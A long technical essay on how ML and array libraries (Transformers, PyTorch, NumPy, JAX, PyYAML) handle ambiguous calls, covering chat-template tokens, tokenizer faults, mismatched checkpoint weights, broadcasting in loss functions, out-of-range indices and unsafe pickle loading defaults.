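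Hugging Face warns that duplicate special tokens hurt the model's performance. Developers can avoid them by setting `add_special_tokens=False` when they tokenize the formatted text, or by letting `apply_chat_template` do the tokenizing. But the library could detect most of these cases by checking whether the text already begins with a start token. Few developers are likely to want two, so a warning would rarely be a false alarm.

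Transformers has also had the opposite problem, a missing start token. Until version 4.43.0, its text generation tool, `TextGenerationPipeline`, left out the token for some models, and Hugging Face acknowledged that this had made them perform worse. The maintainers fixed it by following each tokenizer's default, and listed the fix as a breaking change because it altered the output of existing programs. Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0*, from April 2026, includes a fix for a missing start token in the speech generation tool.

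The same text can also produce different tokens depending on when a program joins its parts. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares Hugging Face's templates with Axolotl, a tool for fine-tuning. Hugging Face joins the pieces as text and then tokenizes the whole, while Axolotl tokenizes each piece separately and joins the resulting token numbers. For a prompt with a start token followed by a square bracket, the bracket became token 29961 with Hugging Face and 518 with Axolotl. A developer who trains with one tool and runs the model with the other introduces a small mismatch, even though the two prompts look identical.

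Transformers handles a related ambiguity well. If the last message in a conversation belongs to the assistant, the developer might want the model to continue that message or to start a new one. `TextGenerationPipeline` continues the message by default, because most models don't support two assistant messages in a row. This is a guess about what the developer wants, but Hugging Face documents it, gives a sound reason for it and provides an argument to override it. If a developer sets options telling `apply_chat_template` both to start a new message and to continue the last one, the library raises an error.

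### Benchmark scores with and without a template

The lm-evaluation-harness is a widely used program for testing language models on benchmarks. According to its *Chat Templates*, it uses a model's template only if the user sets the `--apply_chat_template` flag. Without the flag, a chat model receives the question as plain text. Plain text is the right input for a base model, which has learned no chat format, but it puts a chat model at a disadvantage.

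Asimov's Addendum's *Chat Templates* reports that Llama 2 scored 53.1% with its template and 46.29% without it. The model lost about an eighth of its score through formatting alone, enough to change its place in a ranking. This is only one model, though, and the loss will vary with the model and the benchmark. Towards Data Science's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) still treated it as an open question whether omitting the template lowered benchmark scores. By September 2024, the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking, had started using templates.

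The flag changes two things besides applying the template, so comparing scores with and without it doesn't isolate the template's effect. The harness normally puts a space between the question and the answer, and the flag removes it. Many tests also start with a few solved questions, which the flag presents as earlier turns of a conversation unless the user disables this separately. Two people who report a score "with the chat template" may therefore have used different prompts.

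An error would be wrong, since researchers have good reasons to test models with and without the template. Switching the template on by default would help most people who test chat models, but it would make new scores hard to compare with old ones. The harness could instead warn when a model has a template and the user hasn't set the flag. It would also need to record the setting next to the score, because people who read the results later won't see the warning and are the most likely to be misled.

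### A warning about a faulty Mistral tokenizer

In late 2025, Transformers gained a warning about a tokenizer it was loading incorrectly. Before a tokenizer looks up text in its vocabulary, it splits the text into rough pieces according to a pattern. The files for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct-2503 contained the wrong pattern for Transformers, while Mistral's own library, mistral-common, used the right one.

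Mistral AI's *Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch* illustrates the fault using the word "The" in single quotation marks. The correct pattern keeps the word whole, but the faulty one has a rule for the endings of English contractions. It matches the opening quotation mark and the T as if they were the end of "can't", so the model receives "T" and "he" as separate tokens. Mistral found differences in fewer than 1% of tokens, too few to make the output look broken. The "2503" in the model's name stands for March 2025, about eight months before Transformers released a fix.

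Mistral had given a general warning much earlier. In 2024 pandora-s, in *[AUTO] CVST Tokenizer Badger*, added a notice to another Mistral model's page. It recommended mistral-common because Mistral hadn't tested the Transformers tokenizer, which "might give incorrect results". Developers who loaded the model from code might not have seen it.

The new warning described the fault and gave the fix, which was to set `fix_mistral_regex=True` when loading the tokenizer. If developers did nothing, Transformers kept using the faulty pattern. There is a case for this default, because some developers had already fine-tuned the model with the faulty tokenizer, and their versions had at least partly adapted to its tokens. Mistral AI expected further training to reduce the harm, though possibly with slower learning and weaker results. The corrected pattern is clearly right for the original model, but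 the right choice for a fine-tuned version depends on which tokenizer the developer used in training, and a library can't always detect that.

Version 4.57.2, which included the Mistral fix and its warning, came out on 24 November 2025. Less than a day later, Hugging Face announced version 4.57.3 in its *Releases*, apologised for a bug in loading models from local files and a typo related to the patch, and said it would withdraw 4.57.2.

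The check also triggered the warning for tokenizers unrelated to Mistral. One person in Mistral's discussion had seen the message "a few thousand times" while using a Llama 3 tokenizer. People learn to ignore warnings repeated that often. The advice was also suspect, because if the flag does what its name suggests, a Llama user who followed it could have replaced a correct pattern with Mistral's.

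Hugging Face continued repairing the check into 2026. In version 5.6.0, it made the check stop early for every non-Mistral model and fixed a crash and some unintended requests to the Hub that the check had caused. The same release removed false warnings about an unrelated setting for at least 40 model architectures.

Tokenicer, a library that loads tokenizers for other programs, instead checks the model's configuration and applies the correction by default to the affected Mistral models. Developers can override this with the same `fix_mistral_regex` argument. Most users of the original model get the right tokens without having to read anything, and Llama users see no message about the fault. However, developers who fine-tuned on the faulty tokens need to know about the argument so they can override the default.

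## Checkpoints whose weights do not match the model

When a checkpoint doesn't match the model, some of the model's layers never receive their trained weights. This is worse in one respect than a faulty template or tokenizer, which gives the wrong input to a model that is itself complete.

PyTorch keeps a model's weights in a *state dict*, a dictionary that maps names such as `encoder.weight` to arrays of numbers. When a developer loads a checkpoint into a newly built model, whose weights start out random, PyTorch matches the checkpoint's weights to the model's by name. A name is *missing* if only the model has it and *unexpected* if only the checkpoint has it.

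Sometimes the developer expects the mismatch. For example, a developer who wants to sort reviews into positive and negative might replace the final layer of a trained language model with a new classification layer. The checkpoint has no weights for the new layer, which the developer plans to train next. Other mismatches are unintended. If a developer renames a layer after training, the checkpoint still holds the weights the model needs, but under the old name. In both cases the library finds one missing name and one unexpected name.

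### One renamed layer in two libraries

Suppose a model has four layers called `embed`, `encoder`, `norm` and `head`, each with one array of weights. A developer trains it, saves it, and then renames `encoder` to `body` in the code, so three of the names in the checkpoint still match the model's.

| Call | What happens to `body` | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, `load_state_dict(weights)` | The program stops | An error lists `body.weight` as missing and `encoder.weight` as unexpected |
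| PyTorch, `load_state_dict(weights, strict=False)` | It keeps its random numbers | Nothing, unless the program reads the lists that the function returns |
| Transformers, `from_pretrained(folder)` | It gets random numbers | A logged warning lists the same two names |

PyTorch's `load_state_dict` sets `strict` to `True` by default. It goes through the whole model and copies every array it can, then raises a `RuntimeError` that lists all the problems it found. Dave Kipfer wanted programs that fail fast to report problems together like this. The message includes both the old and new names, so the developer can probably guess the cause at once.

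However, the function copies the three matching layers before it raises the error. A program that catches the exception and continues therefore has the same partly random model as one that set `strict=False`.

Transformers, by contrast, is designed for users who may want to load a checkpoint into a model for a different task. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library's current guide, shows how to load the same Llama 2 checkpoint for text generation, classification and question answering. A checkpoint trained only to generate text has no classification layer, so raising an error for every missing weight would block one of the library's most common uses.

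PyTorch users wanted partial loading too. In an early forum post, *Partial state load (models)*, one user asked for an option to allow it, since training takes a long time and people often add new parts to a model they have already trained. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), PyTorch's official tutorial, now describes partial loading as common and recommends `strict=False` for it. MMEngine, a training library built on PyTorch, changes the default to `strict=False` but still prints the mismatches.

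### The warning in Transformers

Transformers originally logged missing names at the "info" level, which Python normally hides. Hugging Face's *Cleaner warning when loading pretrained models* raised them to warnings because the problem was "a common source of silent mistakes". The new text explained when a developer should and shouldn't expect to see unexpected names, but its only advice for missing names was "You should probably TRAIN this model on a down-stream task". That suits the developer with a new classification layer, but the developer who renamed `encoder` would be retraining a layer whose trained weights are still in the file.

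The same change made the TensorFlow version of the library log a warning even when every weight had loaded correctly, which is likely to teach users to ignore the warning.

One warning can cover both weights that are expected to be new and weights that should have been loaded from the checkpoint. *Some weights of LayoutLMForSequenceClassification were not initialized from the model checkpoint* (alexneakameni) describes a user of Transformers 4.38.1 who loaded LayoutLM, a Microsoft model for reading documents, as a classifier. The message listed the classifier's weights, which had to be new, and then the word embeddings, which turn each of 30,522 tokens into 768 numbers. If the message was accurate, about 23 million trained values were missing from the loaded model. The advice to train the model came after the full list and did not distinguish between the two kinds of weight.

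Version 5 replaced this paragraph with a table called a load report. According to its source code (Hugging Face, 2025), each name gets a status such as MISSING or UNEXPECTED, in colour if the program runs in a terminal. The report also merges numbered layers, so a fault that affects 32 layers can take up one row. The table is much easier to read, but the note on missing weights still recommends training.

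People still have trouble interpreting the loading report. In *AutoModel with ClinicalBERT gives UNEXPECTED warning*, a user whose program ran and gave sensible output asked whether something was wrong. A reply said that probably nothing was, because the library had skipped only some extra layers from the model's original training. The user couldn't have settled this from the report's own note, which says that unexpected weights are fine if users are loading a different architecture but not if they expect an identical one.

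Transformers is stricter about sizes. If the checkpoint's classifier has two categories and the model's has five, the weights have the same names but different sizes. The library prints the report and then raises an error, unless the developer has set `ignore_mismatched_sizes=True`. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives `False` as the default, so the error's opening words, "You set `ignore_mismatched_sizes` to `False`", will puzzle people who never set it. The report is also confusing when the option is on, since its table describes the weights as reinitialized because of the mismatch, while the note underneath describes the checkpoint's weights as loaded. PyTorch also raises an error for mismatched sizes, even with `strict=False`.

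The reporting code has no equivalent setting that turns missing names into an error. A developer who wants that error has to pass `output_loading_info=True` to `from_pretrained`, which returns the lists of names along with the model, and then write the check.

Version 5 of Transformers solves the renaming problem for changes that the library's maintainers know about. Hugging Face's January 2026 release notes, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, describe a new way to declare which checkpoint names correspond to which model names, so that the loading call is no longer ambiguous. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* gives the example of old files that use `LayerNorm.gamma` for what is now called `LayerNorm.weight`. For a private rename in PyTorch, Inkawhich's tutorial recommends changing the names in the state dict before loading it, which takes one line of code in the four-layer example.

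### Trained weights that silently failed to load

The damage is sometimes obvious. Transformers 5 introduced a fault in loading Nemotron-H, a family of NVIDIA models. Zhou traced and fixed it in *respect _no_reinit flag on dt_bias and out_proj.weight* (2026). The library loaded the checkpoint correctly but then ran its initialization code again, which replaced two kinds of trained weight with new random numbers. In one array, the loaded weights differed from those in the file by up to about 26.8. The model answered any input with streams of words like "and and and and".

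This was a silent bug, not an ambiguous call. Comparing names would not have caught it, because every name matched. Transformers already marked each weight loaded from a checkpoint, and the fix makes the initialization code skip the marked weights.

Missing adapter weights are harder to notice. An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while the original model stays fixed. In LoRA, the most popular kind, a layer with weight matrix *W* uses *W* + *BA* instead, where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices (omitting a constant that multiplies *BA*). Developers normally start *B* at zero, so the layer initially behaves as it did before. If a program creates the adapter but fails to load its trained weights, *B* stays at zero, and the model answers as fluently as the original but without anything it learned in the extra training.

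Transformers used to warn about unexpected names in a LoRA file but not about missing ones, so an incomplete file could load without a warning. Hugging Face's *Add warning for missing key in LoRA adapter* added one. A similar fault turned up in 2026 in InvokeAI, a program for generating images. Some LoRA files include the adapter's name in each weight's name, such as `foo.lora_A.default.weight`, but InvokeAI looked for `foo.lora_A.weight`. It classed these files as unknown and silently ignored them.

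A forum thread about Transformers, *"Some weights were not used" message with AutoModel*, shows how easily a reader can confuse a harmless case with a serious one. One user worked out that the checkpoint only held extra weights that the model didn't need, and someone confirmed it. Another user then reported "the same problem" with a TinyLlama model fine-tuned to answer questions, but that user's message also listed the output layer and token embeddings as newly initialized. Those weights should have been in the checkpoint, because the model had already been trained.

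Errors don't always lead to a proper repair either. In *What is the strict=False factor intended for model.load_state_dict?*, a user got PyTorch's error because every name in the checkpoint began with `module.`, a prefix that PyTorch adds when a developer wraps a model to run on several GPUs. Setting `strict=False`, which the user found in an earlier answer, made the error disappear, but the user wrote, "I don't know what this means", and worried about whether the network would learn properly. The worry was justified, because if the prefix was still there, no names matched and all the weights in the supposedly pretrained network were random.

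Routine checks can also miss mistakes in transferring trained weights from one model to another. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes a model of about 120 billion weights that was grown in four stages, with each larger model starting from the trained weights of a smaller one. Several failures along the way passed every quick check and produced a plausible checkpoint or loss, although something the training depended on had already broken.

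*Plumbline* (2026) checked language model training against reference implementations and found 32 silent problems. Five came from conversions that altered a checkpoint, and another five from training runs that resumed in a different state from the one saved. These ten include faults other than missing weights, so they don't show how often a checkpoint's weights fail to match the model. Convergence checks were the first to catch only one of the 32, so a developer who loads a model wrongly can't count on the loss to reveal it.

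### Asking which layers are new

A library could compare array sizes to guess whether a layer was renamed or replaced. In the four-layer example, `encoder.weight` and `body.weight` have the same size, which suggests a rename, whereas a new classifier usually differs in size from the layer it replaces. But large language models contain dozens of layers with identical sizes, so pairing them automatically could put trained weights in the wrong place. A library can therefore suggest a likely rename in an error message, but it should not silently load weights based on matching sizes.

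NVFlare, an NVIDIA library for training a shared model across several organisations, accepts a partial set of weights with a warning, but raises an error if a size differs or if no names match. It would raise an error for the `module.` prefix but only warn about the renamed `encoder`.

TensorFlow lets developers specify whether they meant to load only part of a checkpoint. Its warning about unused checkpoint values lists two methods, `expect_partial()`, which silences the warning when a partial load is intended, and `assert_consumed()`, which checks that everything was used. However, `expect_partial()` silences the warning for any omission, including an accidental one. The warning can also distract from other faults. In *Fine-tuning failed when loading checkpoint*, a user posted it while trying to find out why a training job had failed, and later found the real error, a missing file, further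 up in the logs.

A check on specific names is better, and torchtune already has one for LoRA. Its validation function, documented by PyTorch, identifies the adapter's weights. It raises an error if the base checkpoint lacks any other weight, or if the adapter's file lacks any adapter weight. Because LoRA weights have recognisable names, it is easy to tell newly added weights from those missing from the base checkpoint by mistake.

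Transformers has part of what it would need to do the same for new layers. In the library's code, as adapted by MindNLP for another framework, a model class can use `_keys_to_ignore_on_load_missing` to list weights that a checkpoint may lack. The library uses this list only to suppress unnecessary warnings. The loading function could also take an argument in which the developer names the new layers, such as `classifier`, and raise an error if any other weights are missing. With the LayoutLM checkpoint, it would have accepted the missing classifier weights and raised an error for the missing word embeddings.

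The library could even spare most developers the extra typing. A Transformers checkpoint normally comes with a configuration file that records the saved model's class. If a developer loads the checkpoint into the same class, no weights should be missing, so the sensible default is to raise an error if any are. If the class is different, the library could accept a missing task layer with a warning and still raise an error if weights are missing from the rest of the model. It would have to allow for weights that two layers share, since a file may correctly store those only once.

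Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes a case that even this rule would miss. A developer adds a randomly initialized classification layer to a language model and trains it together with a LoRA adapter. Unless the developer lists the new layer in a setting called `modules_to_save`, the library saves the adapter without it. When the developer loads the model again, the layer's weights are missing, as they were before training, and the library fills them with new random numbers. The classes and names are the same both times, so only the developer knows that the layer should already be trained.

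For that reason, the caller should have to name any new layers, at least when a program loads a model for use rather than for training. Someone adding a classifier would only have to type one more word. Someone who had renamed `encoder` to `body` would have no new layers to name, so the library would raise an error about `body` before the model produced any output.

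## Mismatched shapes, uneven lists and out-of-range indices in array libraries

A model's weights, inputs and outputs are *arrays*, blocks of numbers arranged along one or more axes. An array's *shape* gives its size along each axis, so a table with four rows and three columns has the shape (4, 3). NumPy is the standard array library for Python. PyTorch has its own arrays, and JAX, a library from Google, offers most of NumPy's functions and can run them on GPUs and similar chips.

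A program usually loads a checkpoint once, but it may carry out millions of array operations during training. If the library interprets one of them incorrectly, it usually repeats the mistake at every step. Repeating even a quick check that many times can also slow down the whole job.

### Uneven lists in NumPy

The call `np.array([[1, 2], [3, 4]])` makes a table with two rows and two columns. The lists in `np.array([[1, 2], [1]])` have different lengths, so they don't form a table. The developer may have left out a number, or may want to store two lists of different lengths. For years NumPy treated such calls as the second case without warning and made an *object array*, whose cells hold arbitrary Python objects, in this case the two lists.

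Many operations still run on an object array, but they act on the lists rather than the numbers inside them. Multiplying an object array that holds `[1, 2]` and `[1]` by 2 gives `[1, 2, 1, 2]` and `[1, 1]`, because Python multiplies a list by repeating it. A developer who wanted to double the numbers gets no error.

Picus (2019), in *NEP 34*, proposed raising a `ValueError` instead. (NEPs are NumPy Enhancement Proposals, in which contributors argue for major changes.) Picus argued mainly that people who pass uneven lists rarely want an object array. Those who do can add `dtype=object`, which sets the array's data type explicitly and gives the same result as before. Comments in NumPy's issue tracker had described the old behaviour as unintended since 2014, but none of the suggestions for changing it had led to a lasting change.

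Nobody replied when Picus announced NEP 34 in October 2019. In November, Picus (2019), in *Proposal to accept NEP 34*, gave people seven days to object. One supporter had often seen the mistake when teaching NumPy. Gosling (2019), in *Proposal to accept NEP 34*, thought "a lot less shooting yourself in the foot" was worth a little inconvenience in edge cases. A week later Picus reported no objections.

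The lack of objections was poor evidence that nobody depended on the old behaviour. The first implementation caused failures in several libraries that use NumPy, including SciPy, pandas and Matplotlib, and NumPy's maintainers reverted it before releasing version 1.18. It only deprecated the old behaviour, so it should have produced only warnings, but many projects set their tests to treat warnings as errors, which probably explains the failures. The maintainers of those libraries may not have known that their code created uneven arrays, since NumPy had never issued a warning about them.

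They then fixed the code, and NumPy's maintainers merged a second implementation for version 1.19 in 2020. NumPy warned about uneven lists until version 1.24 made them an error in December 2022, which gave developers about two and a half years to change their programs.

People can also see the error without creating an array themselves, because many NumPy functions convert their inputs to arrays internally. One of these is `assert_equal`, which developers use in tests to check that two values match. A test that compares a result with `[[1, 2], 3]` now needs `np.array([[1, 2], 3], dtype=object)` instead. LangChain's users saw tiktoken's error in a similar way, but here the person who sees the error can fix the call by converting the input first.

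`dtype=object` doesn't fully replace the old default, because it also turns a regular table of numbers into objects. A library that accepts lists from its own users might need numbers when the lists match and objects only when they don't. The pull request *NEP: add np.allow_object to the proposal* (mattip, 2019) suggested a special value as another opt-out. mattip settled on the name `np.allow_ragged`, which other contributors questioned because "ragged" wasn't an established term in NumPy. The final version of NEP 34 doesn't include the value.

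The opt-out, `dtype=object`, also leaves some ambiguity. NumPy turns `[[1, 2], [1]]` into two cells with a list in each, though it could also become one cell that holds everything. But if the lists have the same length, as in `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`, NumPy makes a two-by-two table of separate numbers, even though the developer may have wanted two lists. Picus left this problem for later and suggested creating an empty object array of the right shape and then filling it.

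Picus also decided against a broader rule that some contributors wanted, under which NumPy would create object arrays only when the developer asked for them. This would have affected lists of Python's exact `Decimal` numbers, for example, and Picus found it hard to estimate how many people it would disrupt. For the narrower change, Picus had to assume only that few people use uneven arrays deliberately. That assumption was not based on a count, though the library maintainers were able to fix their code within months.

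Array libraries should raise an error for uneven lists. Developers rarely have a good reason to build an array from them, and those who do need to add only one argument. Without the error, the library creates an object array that causes trouble far from the faulty list. For instance, a program may save the array with pickle and then fail to load it, because NumPy has blocked loading pickled arrays by default since 2019.

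### Broadcasting in loss functions

Array libraries can also combine arrays with different shapes by *broadcasting*, which means repeating an array's values along an axis until the shapes match. The library compares the two shapes axis by axis, starting from the last. Two sizes are compatible if they are equal or if one of them is 1, and a missing axis counts as size 1. Otherwise the library raises an error.

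JAX's *Rank promotion warning* gives a typical example of broadcasting, which adds the row 0, 1, 0 to a table with four rows and three columns. JAX adds the row to each of the four rows, so every number in the middle column goes up by one. Neural network layers normally add the same offsets to every example they process, and broadcasting saves the developer from copying the offsets by hand.

The same rule can spoil a model's training. *Mean squared error* is a common loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The program subtracts each target from its prediction, squares the differences and averages them. If a model predicts 1, 2 and 3 and the targets are 1, 2 and 3, the loss should be 0. But suppose the predictions are in a column, with shape (3, 1), and the targets are in a flat array of three numbers. Broadcasting repeats both until they fill a three-by-three table, so the program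 compares every prediction with every target:

| Squared difference | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prediction 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The developer wanted only the three comparisons on the diagonal. The nine numbers add up to 12, so the loss is 12/9, or about 1.33.

This mismatch is easy to create because a network with a single output returns a column, while the correct answers usually come as a flat array. A user of PyTorch's forum explained this in *Loss Functions Sensitivity to Input Data Size*. With 64 examples, the program makes 4,096 comparisons, of which only 64 pair an output with its own answer.

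The result is worse than a loss that is a bit too high, because the model also learns the wrong thing. If *p* is a prediction, *t* a target and *m* the average target, then:

average of (*p* − *t*)² over all pairs = average of (*p* − *m*)² over the predictions + variance of the targets

The variance doesn't depend on the predictions, so training can only reduce the first part, which is smallest when every prediction equals the average target. In the example, a model that always predicts 2 has a loss of 0.67, half that of the model with perfect predictions. Training therefore pushes the model toward predicting the average target for every input. The loss may still fall at first, as it would in a normal run.

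NumPy returns 1.33 without a message. It subtracts, squares and averages in separate operations, and nothing in the subtraction shows that it is part of a loss. PyTorch's `mse_loss` has more information, because its two inputs are by definition predictions and targets. It warns that the sizes differ and that this "will likely lead to incorrect results due to broadcasting", then returns the same 1.33.

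Developers don't always act on the warning. In *User warning incorrect target size. Sizes appear to be correct*, a user who got the warning with 32 predictions printed both sizes, thought they were the same and asked whether PyTorch had a bug. In *Runtime warning loss.backward resize*, a C++ developer with batches of 64 examples couldn't understand a related warning about a 64-by-64 result. The code ran and the network seemed to fit the data, so the developer asked, among other things, how to make PyTorch print fewer warnings. Someone replied that the likely cause was unintended broadcasting in `mse_loss`.

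People who ask about the mismatch may also get bad advice. On the same forum, modeler asked whether it mattered that 1,500 predictions had the shape (1500, 1, 1) while their targets were flat. The first reply was that PyTorch should broadcast the targets to the necessary shape automatically. modeler then tried predictions of 1, 2 and 3 with targets of 4, 5 and 6. The loss was 9 with matching shapes and 10.33 with the predictions in a column, a 15% difference that few developers would notice without the correct figure for comparison.

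fastai, a library built on PyTorch, had the same fault in its own code. Alex, in *Tabular data, regression problem, MSE loss and mean_squared_error mismatch*, trained a model with fastai's `MSELossFlat`, which flattens both arrays before comparing them. The loss was therefore correct, but fastai's separate function for reporting the mean squared error compared a column with a flat array. The discussion traced the wrong figures to broadcasting and noted that fastai's other metrics might have the same bug. In this case the training was sound, and only the number that a developer would use to judge it was wrong.

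Early versions of PyTorch would have returned 0 for the three predictions. According to PyTorch's documentation, those versions allowed operations on arrays of different shapes if both had the same number of elements, and treated each array as one-dimensional. PyTorch later adopted broadcasting, so the same subtraction now gives a different result. A developer can't tell from the call which rule applies, though neither is wrong in itself.

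PyTorch's maintainers chose an error for another loss, `BCELoss`, which is for yes-or-no predictions and previously gave a warning when sizes didn't match. *Change BCELoss size mismatch warning into an error* gives two reasons: developers had already been told that the sizes should match, and the function gave different results on CPUs and GPUs when they didn't. The maintainers also left open the option of supporting broadcasting later, which would be easy to add because no working program can depend on a call that always fails.

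`mse_loss` gives consistent results, so the second reason doesn't apply to it. Some shape mismatches are also harmless, such as when a program compares many predictions with one shared target. Raising an error for every mismatch would stop programs that calculate the right loss.

`mse_loss` could avoid this with a narrower check that raises an error only when the result would have more elements than either input. Adding a row to a table or comparing many predictions with a single target would pass this check, but comparing a column of three with a flat array of three would fail because the result has nine elements. A developer who wants to compare every prediction with every target could still expand the arrays explicitly first.

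The check wouldn't work for ordinary subtraction, because developers often want a larger result there. For example, subtracting a flat array from a column is a standard way to find the differences between all pairs of points. If NumPy started raising errors for broadcasting, it would break a large share of existing programs. A loss function has a much narrower purpose, so its maintainers can be stricter.

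JAX's `jax_numpy_rank_promotion` setting lets developers choose what happens when an operation combines arrays with different *ranks*, or numbers of axes. The default, `allow`, adds the missing axes silently, as NumPy does. With `warn`, JAX warns the first time it has to add an axis, and with `raise` it stops with an error. Either of these would catch the faulty loss, because a column has two axes and a flat array has one. They wouldn't catch a column combined with a one-row table, which produces an equally large result, because both have two axes.

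With `raise`, JAX also rejects harmless calls, including the documentation's own example of adding a row to a table. With `warn`, it warns only once, and a harmless call early in the program can trigger that warning before a real mistake does. Developers can apply the setting to part of a program, requiring matching ranks while calculating the loss and allowing normal broadcasting elsewhere.

### Out-of-range indices in JAX

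An array of ten numbers has positions 0 to 9. In NumPy, `np.arange(10)[11]` raises an `IndexError` because position 11 does not exist. The equivalent call in JAX, `jnp.arange(10)[11]`, returns 9, the last number in the array.

JAX's *The Sharp Bits*, a guide to the library's pitfalls, says that raising an error from code on an accelerator, such as a GPU, can be "difficult or impossible". JAX compiles functions with a compiler called XLA, and JAX's *The checkify transformation* says that XLA's internal language has no way to throw errors. Python also sends work to the accelerator and carries on before the results arrive, so stopping at the faulty line would mean waiting for the accelerator each time. JAX's developers therefore had to choose what a call returns when it has no correct result.

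They picked different results for reading and writing. JAX's reference page for array updates calls the default mode `promise_in_bounds`, meaning that the developer promises to use only valid positions. In practice, JAX moves an out-of-range read to the nearest valid position and skips an out-of-range write. Developers can choose other behaviour with the `mode` argument. For an array `x` containing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 as decimal numbers:

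| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `x.at[20].get()` | 4, the last value |
| `x.at[20].get(mode='fill')` | NaN, the marker for "not a number" |
| `x.at[20].add(10)` | No change |
| `x.at[20].add(10, mode='clip')` | The last value becomes 14 |

Negative indices count from the end, as in NumPy, so `x[-1]` reads the last value. If a developer miscalculates an index as -1, neither library raises an error.

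A developer who writes `x[20]` makes this promise by default, perhaps without knowing it. JAX's documentation gives the rules for out-of-range access but also advises developers to treat it as undefined behaviour, which means that programs shouldn't rely on any particular result. One reason is that the rules give inconsistent results in training. To work out how to adjust a model, JAX runs the model's calculation in reverse and turns each read into a write. An out-of-range read uses the last value in the array, but JAX skips the matching write, so that value affects the model's output without receiving the corresponding adjustment.

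*The Sharp Bits* compares the choice to invalid floating-point arithmetic, which gives NaN instead of an error. The comparison supports `fill`, which also gives NaN for floating-point arrays, better than the default, which returns the last number in the array. NaN spreads through later calculations and usually turns the loss into NaN too, which a developer will notice, whereas the last number looks like any other result. `fill` is less useful for other types of data. By default it returns an extreme value for integer arrays and `True` for Boolean arrays, where `True` looks the same as real data.

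For example, a language model may store a table with a row of numbers for each position in a text. If the table has 2,048 rows and the text has 3,000 tokens, JAX's default gives the last 952 tokens the row meant for token 2,048. The model still produces text, but it loses the table's information about the order of those tokens.

Amazon's compiler for its own AI chips can catch this mistake. AWS Neuron's *NCC_EVRF056* describes an error for JAX programs that read positions 0 to 9 from an array with only three rows. The message gives the possible range of the indices and lists text longer than the model's position table as a possible cause. If the compiler can't determine the range in advance, out-of-range access can cause errors while the program runs, according to AWS Neuron's list of known limitations. The same JAX program can therefore finish on one kind of chip and fail on another.

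JAX has several tools for restoring the errors, but developers have to turn them on. The most thorough is `checkify`, which rewrites a function so that it returns an error value along with its normal result. With index checks turned on, reading position 100 of a five-number array produces an error value with the message "out-of-bounds indexing" and the line of code. The program must then call `err.throw()` to raise it as a Python exception.

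According to the JAX documentation, large numbers of checks can require a lot of computation, and `err.throw()` makes Python wait for the chip. If a developer forgets to call it, even a program with checks can fail silently. A sensible compromise is to use `checkify` on a few small batches before a long training run and turn it off for the run itself, although this won't catch a faulty index that first appears in later data.

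JAX's *Configuration Options* lists some simpler switches, including `jax_error_checking_behavior_oob`, which can be `ignore` (the default) or `raise`. An experimental option makes failed checks crash the program directly on CPUs and GPUs, but its errors are hard to read and may get lost. JAX can therefore raise errors on at least some hardware, but more slowly or less reliably than NumPy.

The technical limit doesn't explain every silent result. In `jnp.arange(10)[11]`, the array's length and the index are both written in the program, so JAX can compare them before it sends anything to the chip. The `jax_check_static_indices` setting makes this check when the index is already known, but it's also off by default.

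JAX does raise errors in Python when its developers consider a mistake serious enough. `jnp.sum([1, 2, 3])` fails because JAX requires an array, although the intended answer is clearly 6, which NumPy returns. JAX could convert the list, but it would process each element separately, so a long list would slow the program without an obvious reason. The developers chose to raise an error instead, which users can fix by wrapping the list in `jnp.array`.

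A library may also drop an error to stay compatible with NumPy. JAX's `jnp.split` cuts an array at positions the developer supplies, and used to raise a `ValueError` for some out-of-range positions. According to JAX's *Change log*, version 0.11.1, released in August 2026, instead moves these positions to the end of the array and returns empty pieces, as NumPy does.

NumPy raises an error when an ordinary read uses an out-of-range index, so compatibility with NumPy is a reason to turn on `jax_check_static_indices` by default. Some old programs would stop, and their developers might need to select `clip` explicitly. But a developer who asks for position 11 of a ten-number array would learn of the mistake before the chip had done any work.

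## The change of default in PyTorch's torch.load

Loading a malicious pickle file can run a stranger's code, which is more serious than the wrong number an out-of-range index gives a developer in JAX. A call to PyTorch's `torch.load` doesn't show whether the developer wants only the arrays in the file or every Python object in it, and rebuilding those objects can require running code. For years, `torch.load` rebuilt everything by default. Since version 2.6, it has accepted only arrays and a few simple types by default, and it raises an error if the file contains anything else.

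### Earlier changes in NumPy and PyYAML

NumPy can store ordinary numbers without pickle, but it needs pickle for object arrays, the kind it used to create from uneven lists. Version 1.10.0 added an `allow_pickle` argument to `np.load`, which defaulted to `True`. Red Hat noted in its bug tracker that any application that loaded untrusted files therefore remained vulnerable until somebody changed its code. In early 2019 the problem got an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

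In the GitHub thread *numpy load function with evil data will cause command execution*, several contributors thought `False` would have been a better default but disputed that NumPy had a vulnerability. One wrote that the function was "working as documented and designed". Another proposed showing a prominent warning for a release or two before changing anything. The maintainers changed the default without this warning. Harris (2019) announced the change on 21 April in *NumPy 1.16.3 release*. This was a bug-fix release, which people install without expecting their programs to break.

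Some programs did break. Keras comes with a dataset of movie reviews, which form an object array because they differ in length. In *imdb*, Burkardt (2019) got a Keras example running again by temporarily redefining `np.load` with `allow_pickle=True`. Until the original function is restored, every call to `np.load` in the program accepts pickle. TensorFlow's developers put the opt-out in the dataset's own loading function, which is a much better place for it, as a copy of the code published by NetApp (2021) shows. The function also has a checksum for the file it downloads, so a substituted file should fail before NumPy opens it.

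PyYAML reads YAML, a text format for settings files. A single line in such a file could make PyYAML's `load` function call any Python function, including one that runs system commands. The maintainers say that the documentation had warned about this in bold type since the first release in May 2006, and that the library had always offered `safe_load`. They decided against making `safe_load` the default because it handles only part of the format.

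PyYAML 5.1, released on 13 March 2019 according to Red Hat's *PyYAML-5.1 is available*, printed a warning if a call didn't name a loader. It also switched such calls to a new loader, `FullLoader`, which blocked arbitrary function calls. The maintainers suggested passing `FullLoader` explicitly to stop the warning. In July 2020 people found exploits for `FullLoader` too, so developers who had followed this suggestion had vulnerable programs that no longer printed the warning.

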